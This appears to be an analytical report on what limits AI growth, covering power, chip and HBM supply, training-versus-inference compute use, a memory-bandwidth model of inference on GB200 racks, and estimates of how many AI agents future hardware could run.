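Epoch AI based its power estimate on the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that, and training to last three times as long, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts.

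The study projected that American data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 60 needed for other purposes. The largest AI company might get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and use 80 percent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, for one training run.

Power was the first limit to bind largely because Epoch AI cautiously assumed that companies could not get more power than utilities and analysts forecast, since grid connections and transformers took so long to obtain. Yet it calculated that building gas plants for all the chips would add only about 20 percent to the cost of the hardware, or 40 percent by 2030.

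This assumption now looks too cautious. OpenAI expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, whereas the study put the largest company at about 10 gigawatts in 2030. The study also assumed that chips' operations per watt would improve by 28 percent a year, but compute per watt has grown by about 43 percent a year at the largest sites and by a third at OpenAI.

Chip supply is also on course for the study's target. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The world had about 16 million at the end of 2025. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass 100 million in mid-2027. If it only doubled each year, it would pass 100 million in the second half of 2028.

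The study's largest error was about how developers would use their compute. It projected that about 80 percent would be available for training, partly because training compute was growing so fast. OpenAI used half of its 2025 compute for inference, and in 2024 final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and training compute. A developer can therefore have enough chips and power for an enormous training run and still not do it.

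That may be why the record has risen slowly recently. More than a year after Grok 4's release, its training run was still the largest known, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although developers may have done larger undisclosed runs. If that is the true record at the end of 2026, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. A run the size of Grok 4's would also be thousands of times too small to test the latency limit. The data limit is closer, as the study estimated that all the text on the indexed web could support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 160 times the size of Grok 4's.

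So far the order of the first two limits fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026. The study's claim that packaging and HBM restrict chip production has held up well. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from 2025, again found growth to 2030 feasible. It listed chip or energy shortages, changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the possible causes of a slowdown.

### Different uses have different limits

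A single machine can run short of memory speed in one task and of processing speed in another. Sevilla modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 for B users at once. Each user sends 8,000 tokens of text and receives 1,000. The processors can read a prompt's tokens in parallel, so reading is mostly limited by how fast they calculate. The model has to write its answer one token at a time and fetch its own weights from memory at every step, so writing is mostly limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. If the two kinds of work overlap perfectly, the time in milliseconds to serve everyone is

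**max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B).**

The first term is the processors' work and the second is the memory's. With 400 users, the processors need 600 milliseconds and the memory needs 1,069, so the processors are idle 44 percent of the time and faster ones would not help. With 1,200 users, the processors need 1,800 milliseconds and the memory needs 1,469, so faster memory would not help. The limit switches from memory to processors at about 869 users.

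Real machines fall short of these speeds. When Sevilla fitted the model to benchmark results, processors reached 65 percent of their rated speed and memory only 30 percent. Dividing the two terms by those percentages moves the crossing point to about 4,500 users, so memory is the limit over a much wider range. This estimate ignores refinements such as using a small model to guess several tokens ahead, which reduces the number of memory reads.

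AI agents use a lot of memory because at each step they reread what they have already seen. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reported that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion.

Counting operations is therefore a poor way to measure how many agents the world's chips can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Combining the index with chip sales gives the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity for agents, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Each unit of raw compute could support almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If operations had been the only limit on running agents,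 the two growth rates would have been the same.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, from the month before, Li and Bye (2026) treated high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the limit on hardware production. They used projected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

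These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because data-centre construction could delay the hardware, as Li and Bye note. They also depend heavily on the choice of model. The working hours imply about 33 million to 167 million of the most capable agents, so the same hardware could run 11 to 57 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, starts from power instead. It ranks systems by how many agents they can run per megawatt while answering fast enough for users. That is the right measure for an owner with a fixed grid connection and a choice of chips, while Li and Bye's method suits an industry that can't get enough HBM.

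Nvidia also prefers to measure performance per megawatt. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. This is the company's own measurement of its best case. If owners achieved even a third of that gain, power would limit them far less, and they would want as many of the new chips as the memory supply allowed.

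Demand may turn out to be the binding limit. Li and Bye calculated that if just a fifth of the compute served paying users at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. By comparison, leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably fall before so much capacity sat idle, but if demand still fell short, more chips, power or memory would not increase the industry's sales.
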